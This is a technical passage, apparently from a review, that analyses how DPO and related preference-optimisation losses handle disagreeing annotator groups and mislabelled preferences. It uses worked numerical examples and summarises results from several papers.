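The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. These questions have one correct answer, so the gain is little evidence of how well AuxDPO handles conflicts between people. AuxDPO used nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors.

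### How much average utility DPO can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad these errors can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, then divide the best average utility any model could achieve by the average utility the trained model achieves. A method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be over all possible populations. A distortion of 5 means people may get, on average, only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

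The bounds depend on how consistently people choose. A person prefers X to Y with probability σ(b × (utility of X − utility of Y)). When b is large, people almost always choose the answer they value more, even if the difference is modest. The paper writes b as β, but this β is unrelated to the KL weight.

If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

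when there are many possible answers. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at most the square of this number.

| b | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large b, DPO's distortion is at least about b, twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no rival can beat on average, achieves the minimum.

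The proof of the unavoidable minimum uses a population much like the one in the 90 to 10 example. Suppose b = 10, and 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Votes on every pair of answers then split 50 to 50, because the minority's near-certain votes for A exactly balance the majority's slight preference against it. A has five times the average utility of any other answer, but it can't be identified from the votes.

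A KL limit can make DPO much worse. Suppose that b = 10 and that one person in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. C beats A and B almost every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.025% of the time, compared with 0.022%). If nearly all comparisons involve C, B therefore gets a higher implied reward than A.

Now suppose the reference model hardly ever writes C, and the KL limit keeps C rare. That leaves A and B, and the trained model writes B, although A's average utility is 500 times B's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss of utility can grow exponentially with b. If the developer selects the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the loss can exceed any limit set by b.

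The exponential case occurs only when the answers in the data are very different from those the reference model generates. A developer who samples both answers from the reference model avoids that mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues don't know whether such large losses are then possible. Developers who reuse public preference data don't have this protection. These bounds all describe the worst population the researchers could construct, so they don't predict the loss in a typical dataset.

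### Linking labels to people

Because the problem comes from anonymous labels, Shirali and colleagues consider what a developer could do with some information about the annotators. The least demanding option is to record which labels came from the same person. In the 90 to 10 example, a randomly chosen person who judged the pair twice would choose A both times with 35% probability, compared with 31% if everyone had the same mild preference. This difference shows that people disagree, even though the vote share is 56% in both cases.

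The developer doesn't need to repeat the same question. Two labels from each person on any two pairs are enough to train a model that predicts how one person's choices go together. From its predictions, the developer estimates V, the variance of the reward gap between people, and puts it into an improved approximation of the vote share:

vote share ≈ σ(g) + ½ × σ''(g) × V

Here g is the average reward gap and σ'' is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three types of people, DPO favoured a compromise between the types, whereas the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

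However, the approximation is accurate only when reward gaps don't vary too much. On a single pair, when training starts from the reference model, the correction increases the lead of whichever answer has more votes. The correction is most needed in conflicts like the 90 to 10 example, but there it raises A's implied lead from 0.24 to 0.28, even though the true average is a lead of 0.6 for B.

A more demanding option is to have every type of person label every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO can then find the average reward if it trains only on pairs where all types agree, with the implied reward gap multiplied by the number of types. Suppose the 90 to 10 population consists of ten equally large types, nine of them mildly in favour of A and one strongly opposed. The odds that all ten choose A, rather than all ten choosing B, are

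e^(9 × 0.5 − 10.5) = e^(−6)

or about 1 to 403. The exponent is ten times the average reward gap of −0.6, so unanimous votes reveal the average exactly. But all ten types would agree in only about one comparison in 6,400, and the developer would have to throw the rest away.

Shirali and colleagues tried to find a loss that also uses the contested pairs. They proved that if there are more than three types, no such loss can train the language model directly, depend on the answers only through the trained and reference models' probabilities, and always find the average-reward optimum given enough data.

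Split votes depend on more than the average reward gap. With four types, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B depend only on the sum of the four reward gaps. The odds that the first two types choose A and the others B, rather than the reverse, depend on the sum of the first two gaps minus the sum of the other two. Two populations with the same average can therefore split very differently, and a loss that responded to the splits would give them different results.

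Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement-only loss on Llama-3-8B, using Anthropic's dialogues relabelled for three invented types of annotator who prefer different response lengths. The trained model's implied rewards matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The researchers got the labels by simulating votes on each pair until all three types agreed. Human annotators can't do this, so the test doesn't show how much data the method would discard in practice.

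A developer can keep the contested data by giving up direct training. The developer instead trains a separate reward model for each annotator type, averages the models' scores, relabels the dataset with the averages and then runs ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues consider this the more practical route. It requires knowing each annotator's type, plus extra training and storage for every type.

If the labels are already anonymous, a developer can at least look for signs of conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method identified answers on which the two goals conflicted. But Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators can't generally recover the true variance between people from anonymous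 labels, so a wide range is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how strongly anyone objects.

### Whether intensities can be compared

All of these remedies aim at the average reward, which makes sense only if one person's reward gap can be compared with another's. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap measures how consistently someone chooses, which isn't the same as how strongly they feel, so a careful rater counts for more than a careless one who feels the same way. Suppose everyone in the 90 to 10 example clicks the wrong button 2% of the time. The minority would then appear to have a gap of about 3.9, however offended they were. The majority's gap would barely change, and the estimated average would favour A.

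Shirali and colleagues offer a partial defence of averaging. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, so comparison data can't show whether one person is better off overall than another. They prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of rewards gives the same ranking whatever these constants are. This rules out goals such as maximising the reward of the worst-off type, but it doesn't justify the weights. If some people choose more noisily than others, weighting their estimated rewards equally doesn't weight their interests equally.

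Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's utilities to the same range, which prevents any one person from dominating the average, but their distortion ratio still depends on facts that the labels don't contain. Dividing the reward gaps by 10.5 and setting b = 10.5 fits the 90 to 10 example into their framework. Majority members make the same choices whether they value B at 0 and A at 0.048 or B at 0.952 and A at 1, yet always giving A has a distortion of 2.3 in the first case and only 1.06 in the second.

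Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of goal is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. They also warn against treating a trained model as a statement of what a population values.

A developer who refuses to compare how strongly people feel still faces the problem, because a majority vote then counts a slight preference and a serious objection equally. The difference in the example is large enough to act on without precise measurements. B has the higher average reward if being offended matters more than nine times as much as the majority's slight preference. A developer could reasonably judge that it does after asking the people who object how badly the answer would affect them.

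## Giving groups, or chosen and rejected answers, equal weight

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can change how much each group counts without measuring how strong anyone's preferences are. Equal group weighting gives each group the same total weight in the loss, whatever its size. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Some papers use "balanced" to mean that the loss gives equal weight to the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. This doesn't give a minority more influence, because every label has a chosen and a rejected answer, whoever gave it.

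### One pair under three weightings

Suppose 90% of raters belong to a group in which 60% prefer answer A to answer B. The other 10% belong to a group in which 95% prefer B. Each rater labels the pair once, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

If every label counts equally, A's vote share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 54.5%. If each group counts equally, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 32.5%. The table shows how often the trained model gives A under each weighting and under worst-group training.

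| Weighting | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 54.5% | 86% | 61% |
| Every group counts equally | 32.5% | 0.07% | 15% |
| Worst-group training | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Equal group weighting makes each label from the small group count nine times as much as a label from the large one. At β = 0.1, this replaces a model that mostly gives A with one that almost never does, rather than producing a compromise. This happens because a small β exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead after weighting.

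The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer splits the large group into two halves with the same opinions, each of the three groups gets a third of the weight, and A gets 3% instead of 0.07%. Splitting the large group into nine groups, each with 10% of the raters, brings A back to 86%. With only two groups, shrinking the small one from 10% of raters to 1% doesn't change A's share, although each of its labels then counts 99 times as much as a label from the large group.

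Whether equal weighting is fairer depends on what the developer compares. A model that always answers A gives 60% of the large group and 5% of the small group the answer they prefer. A model that always answers B does so for 40% of the large group and 95% of the small group. Switching from A to B therefore raises the small group's share by 90 percentage points and lowers the large group's by 20, but the share of all raters who get their preferred answer falls from 54.5% to 45.5%. A model that gives each answer half the time satisfies 50% of both groups.

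### Why worst-group training stops at a margin of zero

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues applied worst-group training to preference losses and called the method Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO). Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method with a different purpose, has the same abbreviation.

Worst-group training usually works by giving each group a weight. After each step, the weights shift towards the groups with the highest losses, and the model then trains on the weighted loss. To find where this ends for a single pair, let z = β × h, where h is the margin of A over B. If a share p of a group prefers A, the group's average DPO loss is

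log(1 + e^z) − p × z

At z = 0 this is log 2 for every group, whatever its opinion. In the example, the large group has p = 0.6 and the small group has p = 0.05, so

large group's loss − small group's loss = −0.55 × z

When z is positive, the small group has the higher loss. Its slope, σ(z) − 0.05, is positive, so a larger margin raises the worst-group loss. When z is negative, the large group has the higher loss. Its slope, σ(z) − 0.6, is negative, so moving further towards B also raises the worst-group loss. The worst-group loss is therefore lowest at z = 0.

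This holds for any two groups on opposite sides of an even split, regardless of their sizes and how lopsided their opinions are, and it also holds for IPO. A zero margin means training has left the balance between A and B as it was in the reference model. The 50% in the table therefore comes from the reference model. If that model had given A 10%, worst-group training would have left A at 10%.

If most people in both groups prefer the same answer, training fits the more divided group. When 60% of one group and 90% of the other prefer A, the margin ends up the same as if training had used only the 60% group, which gives A a probability of 98% at β = 0.1.

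Worst-group training can shift less weight to a small group than equal weighting does. In the example, the weights settle at 82% for the large group and 18% for the small one, since 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.05 is about one half. The large group makes up 90% of the raters, so its influence falls only slightly.

The small group gets so little weight because a group's loss includes disagreement among its own members. No model can bring the large group's loss below 0.673, since its members are split 60 to 40, while the small group's can fall to 0.199. At a zero margin both losses are 0.693, which is close to the large group's minimum but far above the small group's. A developer could subtract each group's minimum from its loss before comparing the groups. On this pair, that would move A from 50% to 0.02% at β = 0.1.

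### How a second question changes the result

Worst-group training compares the groups' average losses over all the prompts in a dataset. Suppose the dataset also has a question with answers C and D, and most members of each group prefer C. The labels for A and B are unchanged, and the model can adjust its margin on each question separately.

| Large group's preference for C | Small group's preference for C | Model's probability for A at β = 0.1 |
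|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 95% | 95% |

The result for A and B swings from one extreme to the other depending on which group is more divided about C, an unrelated question. In the first row, the small group is more divided about C, so its average loss is higher and training gives it about half the total weight. That extra weight also applies to A and B, where the group strongly favours B. In the second row, the large group is more divided about C and gets about 95% of the weight.

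The zero-margin result also doesn't hold when the model can't adjust each margin separately. If A is the longer answer, and both groups prefer the longer answer on most other questions, the model may learn to write longer answers in general and so move towards A. Real training runs also stop before the weights and margins have settled. The result for one pair therefore shows a risk of worst-group training when groups directly disagree, but we can't use it to predict how a model will answer a particular question.

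### Worst reward and worst regret

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies the worst-group idea to rewards instead of losses. It fits separate reward models to groups with different preferences, then trains the language model to maximise the lowest average reward that any group receives.

On the A and B pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives the large group a reward gap of log(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of A, and the small group a gap of log(95/5), or 2.94, in favour of B. As Shirali and colleagues argued, comparison data can't show which group is worse off. The answer depends on the zero point the developer has to choose for each group.

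| Which reward counts as zero for each group | Model's probability for A |
|---|---|
| The reward for its less preferred answer | 88% |
| The midpoint of its two rewards | 50% |
| The reward for its preferred answer | 12% |

These figures come from setting the two groups' average rewards equal. A KL penalty at β = 0.1 with an even reference model doesn't change them.

Measuring regret avoids the need to choose a zero point for rewards. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with the model that suits it best, so any constant added to its rewards cancels out. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret in MinMax-DPO. According to *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), the method trains one model for each type of rater and answers each prompt with one of these models at random, using the probabilities that minimise the largest regret. If regret means lost average reward, MinMax-DPO gives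 A about 12% in the example. The small group's strong preference therefore counts for more than in worst-group training, but this depends on treating the two groups' reward gaps as comparable.

Developers can use MinMax-DPO without knowing which group each rater belongs to. A companion method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each rater's type from their labels and training the models on labels weighted by those estimates. The approach works only if the estimated types correspond to real differences between raters.

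### A test with one shared and one contested preference

Ferrara and colleagues compared these weightings in September 2026. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and added a signature to the end of most answers. The first names in the signatures came from published lists of names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters, in three classes of 20, then voted on the pairs. The researchers set the raters' name preferences themselves, so the experiment tests how training handles a known preference and does not measure human prejudice.

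When the texts in a pair differed only in the name, each class gave about 70% to 73% of its votes to the name associated with women. The classes disagreed about names associated with Black people, which got about 91% of the votes in one class, 71% in another and 41% in the third. The dataset therefore contains one preference that every class shares and one that a third of the raters oppose.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, both at β = 0.1 for 1,000 steps. The table shows how much probability the models gave to names associated with women and with Black people when signing an answer.

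| Method | Women, 0.5B | Black people, 0.5B | Women, 8B | Black people, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Worst-group DPO | 92.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 92.3% | 70.2% | – | – |
| BA-DPO | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |

If the dataset contained only pairs that differ in the name, worst-group training should have left the contested preference at the reference model's level and kept the shared preference, because all the classes agree on it. The actual models moved in that direction but fell far short. In log-odds, worst-group training cut DPO's shift by 42% and 48% for the contested preference, and by 23% and 15% for the shared one.

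Ferrara and colleagues explain the weak effect by arguing that a bias common to every group isn't a disagreement between groups. This explanation fits the shared preference, but one class did oppose the other two on the contested preference. The shortfall on the contested preference is more likely due to the rest of the dataset. Each class's loss was an average over all its pairs, and most pairs also differed in answer quality or didn't differ in the name at all. The runs may also have been too short to reach the optimum.

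EM-DPO put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into a single type, so it failed to find the three classes. Its result for the contested preference is closer to even partly because the mixture included a model with the opposite preference. The result also varied between runs, with an uncertainty of about 16 percentage points. The researchers wrote their own versions of the worst-group method and MinMax-DPO, so the original implementations might perform differently.

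### Removing a preference instead of reweighting it

BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, doesn't change the groups' weights. The developer names an attribute that shouldn't affect the model, such as the name in a signature, and the loss for one label becomes

−log σ(β × h(chosen, rejected) + θ × d)

Here d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 otherwise. The developer trains the number θ along with the language model. If raters keep choosing answers with the attribute, θ can account for those choices, so the model doesn't have to learn to favour the attribute. The developer discards θ after training.

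The labels can't determine how much of a preference belongs in θ, because increasing the reward for the attribute and lowering θ by the same amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged. In practice, training starts with θ at zero and the model at the reference, and most of the preference ends up in θ, so the attribute stays close to its original rate. A developer can also set a target rate, but Ferrara and colleagues stress that the choice is normative.

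BA-DPO can give each rater a separate θ, but this made almost no difference to the trained model. The model's input doesn't identify which rater will read the answer, so the model can't reproduce differences between raters. The separate values did help predict votes. With one shared θ, predictions for the class that opposed the contested preference were no better than chance.

The table shows that BA-DPO removed most of the preference on both attributes, including the contested one. A developer who considers the preference a bias would call this a success, but one who considers it a legitimate difference in taste would see it as overriding the groups on both sides. The test also favours BA-DPO, because the researchers generated the votes with the same formula that the method assumes.

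A second test used MultiPref, whose 227 human raters tend to prefer longer answers. With each rater treated as a separate group, worst-group training of the smaller model produced answers averaging 390 tokens, compared with 385 for DPO and 289 for the reference model. BA-DPO with one shared θ reduced the average to 341. Most raters shared the preference for length, so the groups differed too little on it for worst-group training to help much.

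### Normalising rewards within each group

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for differences between groups in reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training reinforces an answer if its reward is above the average for that set and discourages it if the reward is below. The "group" in the name is this set of answers, not a group of people.

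Wang and colleagues instead compare each answer with the past rewards of users who have similar preferences:

(reward − user group's average reward) / standard deviation of the user group's rewards

Suppose a user group's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a new set of answers averages 0.5, an answer with a reward of 0.5 gets no reinforcement from the standard method, because it is average for its set. Under the new method it scores +1, because its reward is one standard deviation above the user group's average. This prevents answers for a group that is hard to please from being judged against the rewards of one that is easy to please.

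In one experiment on the MovieLens-1M dataset, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters used people's profiles and viewing histories to predict which film they would watch next. The researchers grouped users by profile, and the gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between user groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
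| Normalising by user group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Normalising by each user group's history | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Variational Preference Learning, which infers hidden preferences from data, was almost as accurate as the new method but had twice the gap between groups. Average accuracy can therefore rise while groups are treated less equally. The new method mainly raised accuracy and narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points. The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random, so the method depends on groups that reflect real differences.

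The prompt includes the user's profile, so the model can predict different films for different people, and the task doesn't involve a conflict like the one between A and B. For the same reason, each set of answers in the standard method already belongs to one user. The method's formula doesn't compare rewards between users, which weakens the researchers' claim that it favours the majority by doing so.

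### Choosing whom to ask

Group weights can't correct labels that misrepresent a group, and equal group weighting increases the effect of errors in a small group's labels. This matters when a developer uses an AI model to predict people's preferences because human labels are expensive. In the 90 to 10 example, suppose the AI wrongly predicts that the small group is evenly split. With equal group weighting at β = 0.1, this error would raise the trained model's figure for A from 0.07% to 88%. If every label counted equally, it would raise the figure only from 86% to 97%.

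In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proposed a way to decide which AI labels to replace with human ones. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A human label has no error, so each one raises that person's utility. The method chooses the labels that are expected to increase total welfare most. In simplified form, the value of one more human label is

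expected reduction in error × person's weight × (person's current utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

With ρ = 1, the last factor disappears and the method simply reduces weighted error. A lower ρ gives more weight to people whose labels are currently poor. The main experiments used ρ = −5. At that value, reducing the error for someone with a utility of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same reduction for someone at 0.9. A target group, a random 10% of the people, also had double weight in these experiments.

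These priorities can conflict. The researchers prove that if ρ is low enough, and only one allocation achieves the highest minimum utility, the method maximises the lowest utility in the population, whatever extra weight the target group has. With ρ = 1, the weights affect the choice, and suitable weights can meet any set of group minimum standards that the budget allows.

Ding and colleagues estimated the AI's errors without seeing human labels by comparing its predictions with those of three other language models. They expected a larger error where the AI's prediction differed from the other models' average. The method can miss errors that all the models share, such as a stereotype about a group.

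They then used DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 20% true labels and 80% AI labels. Prioritising the target group and people with poor labels recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels, measured by how well the model predicted people's preferences.

This training experiment used invented personas with synthetic preferences, not labels from people, and the researchers simulated collecting labels by revealing existing ones. The model also receives a description of the persona whose preference it has to predict, so better labels can help every persona at once. A model that gives everyone the same answer would still have to settle the conflict between A and B.

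### Unequal gradients for chosen and rejected answers

Papers about balancing the chosen and rejected answers start from the derivatives of the DPO loss for one label. Treating the two probabilities as separate variables gives

derivative for the chosen answer = −β × σ(−β × h) / π(chosen)

derivative for the rejected answer = β × σ(−β × h) / π(rejected)

When the DPO loss is differentiated with respect to each answer's probability, the size of the chosen answer's derivative divided by the size of the rejected answer's is π(rejected)/π(chosen), so the less probable answer has the larger derivative. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, give an example in which the chosen answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.02, which makes the rejected answer's derivative five times as large. They conclude that DPO mostly teaches a model to avoid bad answers rather than to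 produce good ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the derivatives alone. Training changes a model's parameters, and the probabilities change as a result. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score s, and its probability is proportional to e^s. The loss then depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, so training pushes the two scores equally hard in opposite directions. After a small step of size ε, the probabilities in the example change by

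chosen: +0.10 × (1 − 0.10 + 0.02) × ε = +0.092 × ε

rejected: −0.02 × (1 + 0.10 − 0.02) × ε = −0.022 × ε

The chosen answer gains about four times as much probability as the rejected answer loses. The rejected answer's large derivative means only that the loss is sensitive to tiny changes in a small probability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is already balanced in terms of log-probabilities.

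Real language models don't have a separate score for every answer. The chosen and rejected texts often share words and ideas, so lowering the probability of one can lower the other's. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, observed runs in which the chosen answer became less probable than it had been in the reference model. The DPO and IPO losses allow this as long as the rejected answer's probability falls even faster. This is a practical problem even if the derivatives don't cause it.

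### Three balanced losses

Balanced-DPO, AdaDPO and BPO each change how the loss treats the two halves of a pair. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) multiply the chosen answer's part of the margin by λ and the rejected answer's part by 1 − λ, where

λ = log π(rejected) / (log π(chosen) + log π(rejected))

With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, λ is 0.63. If training starts from these probabilities, the derivative for the rejected answer is at first about three times as large as the derivative for the chosen answer, instead of five times. The correction is much weaker for full responses. With log-probabilities of −200 and −220, λ is only 0.52, while the derivatives differ by a factor of about 500 million. When λ is close to one half, Balanced-DPO is almost the same as ordinary DPO with half the β, so comparing the two methods at the same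 β mixes the effect of the balancing with the effect of a smaller β.

The basic form of AdaDPO corrects the imbalance exactly. It multiplies β for the chosen answer by π(chosen)/π(rejected), which is 5 in the example, and treats this factor as a constant when calculating the update. The version that Chen and colleagues tested instead uses probabilities relative to the reference model, averages them over tokens and limits the factor to 2.

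BPO replaces the margin with the smaller of two numbers:

min(r(chosen), −α × r(rejected))

Here r is β times the log of an answer's probability relative to the reference model, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose r is −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one. DPO uses the difference, 3, which gives a loss of only 0.05. BPO with α = 1 uses the chosen answer's −1, which gives a loss of 1.31, and the next update raises only the chosen answer's probability. Once that answer has caught up, BPO switches to lowering the probability of the rejected one.

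| Loss | Training data | Measure | DPO | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced-DPO | SafeRLHF | Safety rate | 68.2% | 86.2% |
| Balanced-DPO | Anthropic's dialogues | Safety rate | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| AdaDPO | UltraFeedback | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AdaDPO | UltraFeedback | Win rate on Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| BPO | Maths problems | Average accuracy on five tests | 41.0% | 46.7% |

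Balanced-DPO has the largest gain, but that result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, with reward models as judges. Ma and colleagues also tried a more direct correction, but its training was unstable and its safety rate on SafeRLHF was slightly below DPO's.

The two AdaDPO results in the table are the best from 16 combinations of learning rate and β, and both differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty. AdaDPO still had the higher length-adjusted win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations. However, in a separate test, raising the limit on its factor from 2 to 10, which allows more complete balancing of the derivatives, reduced that win rate from 44.2% to 34.9%. This suggests that unequal derivatives are not the main problem with DPO.

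Sun and colleagues claim that BPO gains 11.7 points over DPO on this model, but they measure the gain from 35.0%, the model's score before training. BPO scores 5.7 points higher than the DPO-trained model, and most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Combining the new margin with DPO's logistic loss gave 44.5% accuracy, and they reached the full 46.7% with a different loss function.

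None of these losses was tested on groups with opposing preferences. Each pair in the maths data has one correct answer and one wrong answer. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, and the studies that used human labels didn't report results separately for different groups of raters.

The changes can still affect a split vote. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model favours neither, and 70% of labels prefer A. The basic form of AdaDPO multiplies each label's pull by twice the current probability of its chosen answer, so labels for A pull harder as A becomes more likely. At both β = 1 and β = 0.1, the trained model gives B less than its 30% share of the labels. At β = 1 it settles at about 78% for A, compared with 70% under DPO. At β = 0.1 it settles at 98.8%, slightly less extreme than DPO's 99.98%, because the larger coefficient also makes the loss on A's labels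 shrink sooner.

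## Labels that contradict each other because some are wrong

A label can also be a mistake. Suppose each of the 100 people in the 70 to 30 vote has a 10% chance of marking the answer they don't prefer. On average, 7 of the 70 who prefer A then mark B, and 3 of the 30 who prefer B mark A, so the developer gets 66 labels for A and 34 for B. Of the 34 labels for B, 27 come from people who prefer B and 7 are mistakes, but the developer can't tell which are which from the labels alone.

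### How flips change the DPO target

If a share s of people prefers A and each label flips with probability ε, A's expected share of the labels is

s × (1 − ε) + (1 − s) × ε

Flips move this share towards 50%, but it stays on the same side of 50% as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. In the example, a flip rate of 10% cuts DPO's target score gap from 0.85 to 0.66, and a rate of 30% cuts it to 0.32. A flip rate of ε multiplies IPO's margin by 1 − 2ε whatever the vote split, so the margin shrinks by 20% at a flip rate of 10% and by 60% at 30%. If everyone prefers A, a flip rate of 10% gives DPO a finite target gap of 2.2. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference model, that still makes A several billion times as probable as B. With many labels per pair, a moderate flip rate therefore barely changes which answer the model gives.

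When each pair has only one label, there are no other labels for that pair to offset a flipped one. If 10% of labels are flipped, a model that memorises individual labels learns the wrong answer on 10% of the pairs. Stopping training before the model memorises individual labels limits this damage, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the patterns that many pairs share.

The wrong labels also pull harder as the model improves. Suppose the model's score gap on every pair implies a 95% chance of the right label. Each correct label pulls with a strength of 0.05 and each wrong one with 0.95. At a flip rate of 10%, the wrong labels supply about two thirds of the total pull. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, observed a similar concentration when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO for three epochs (passes through the data). A few pairs accounted for a growing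 share of each update, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. Some of those few pairs may have been difficult rather than wrongly labelled.

### Smoothing the labels or subtracting the flips

Two standard corrections need only an assumed flip rate ε, which they apply to every label. Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. With z = β × h(chosen, rejected), the losses for one label are

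cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(z) − ε × log σ(−z)

rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) × log σ(z) + ε × log σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO is a form of label smoothing. It splits each label into a vote of 1 − ε for the chosen answer and a vote of ε for the rejected one. rDPO has the opposite sign on the second term, so it subtracts the loss that flips should add on average. Take a label that ought to favour A. It does so with probability 1 − ε and favours B with probability ε. When we average the rDPO loss over these two cases, the terms for B cancel, and what remains is exactly the DPO loss for the correct label.

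The difference is easiest to see in how hard each label pulls. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the strength as 1 − p for DPO, 1 − p − ε for cDPO and 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, where p = σ(z) is the probability that the model implies for the label. At an assumed flip rate of 10%, this gives:

| Model's probability for the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
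| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.075 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.175 |

On a pair with a single label, cDPO raises the model's probability for that label until it reaches 90%, and lowers it if it goes higher. Its target margin is therefore finite, at 22 nats when β = 0.1. In rDPO, the gradient weight never falls below 0.125, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. If the model can treat each pair separately, rDPO pushes it to memorise a wrong label even more strongly than DPO does. rDPO's correction works only on average, across labels that the model has to treat alike.

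With many labels per pair, the positions reverse. If A has a share q of the labels, the targets are

cDPO: (1 − ε) × q + ε × (1 − q)

rDPO: (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the 66 to 34 labels in the example, rDPO with the correct flip rate recovers the true 70%. cDPO moves the target to 63%, as if another tenth of the labels had flipped.

### When the minority is not a mistake

Suppose the 70 to 30 vote contains no errors, but the developer assumes it does. The table shows A's target vote share under each correction. This share equals the model's probability for A at β = 1 with a neutral reference model.

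| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 66% | 75% |
| 20% | 62% | 83% |
| 30% | 58% | 100% |

rDPO in effect removes the assumed number of flips from both sides before it counts the votes. At 10%, it takes 10 labels from each side, which leaves 60 to 20, or 75%. At 30%, it leaves 40 to 0, so the minority has no weight at all. At an assumed rate of 40%, the 30 labels for B would have negative weight, and training would reward the model for contradicting them.

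cDPO instead moves the target towards an even split. That helps the minority a little, although at β = 0.1 and an assumed rate of 10%, B still gets only 0.13%, compared with 0.02% under DPO and 0.002% under rDPO.

A developer could easily choose a flip rate that removes the minority view's influence. When people split 70 to 30, two people chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. If the developer attributes all of this disagreement to mistakes, the estimated flip rate is exactly 30%, and rDPO would then treat every dissenting label as an error to subtract.

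### Estimating which labels are wrong

Corrections for random flips can fail when the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair its own flip rate. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

−log[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

A logistic regression predicts the label error rate ε from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the model and their implied rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, the loss reverses the label.

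FA-DPO also limits the gradient weight of a label that the model considers unlikely. At a flip rate of 10%, a label to which the model gives a probability of 5% has a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.95 in DPO. On a split vote with a constant flip rate, however, FA-DPO has the same target as rDPO. If 70% of the labels favour one response, both losses train the model to prefer it with a probability of 75% at an assumed flip rate of 10%, and 100% at 30%.

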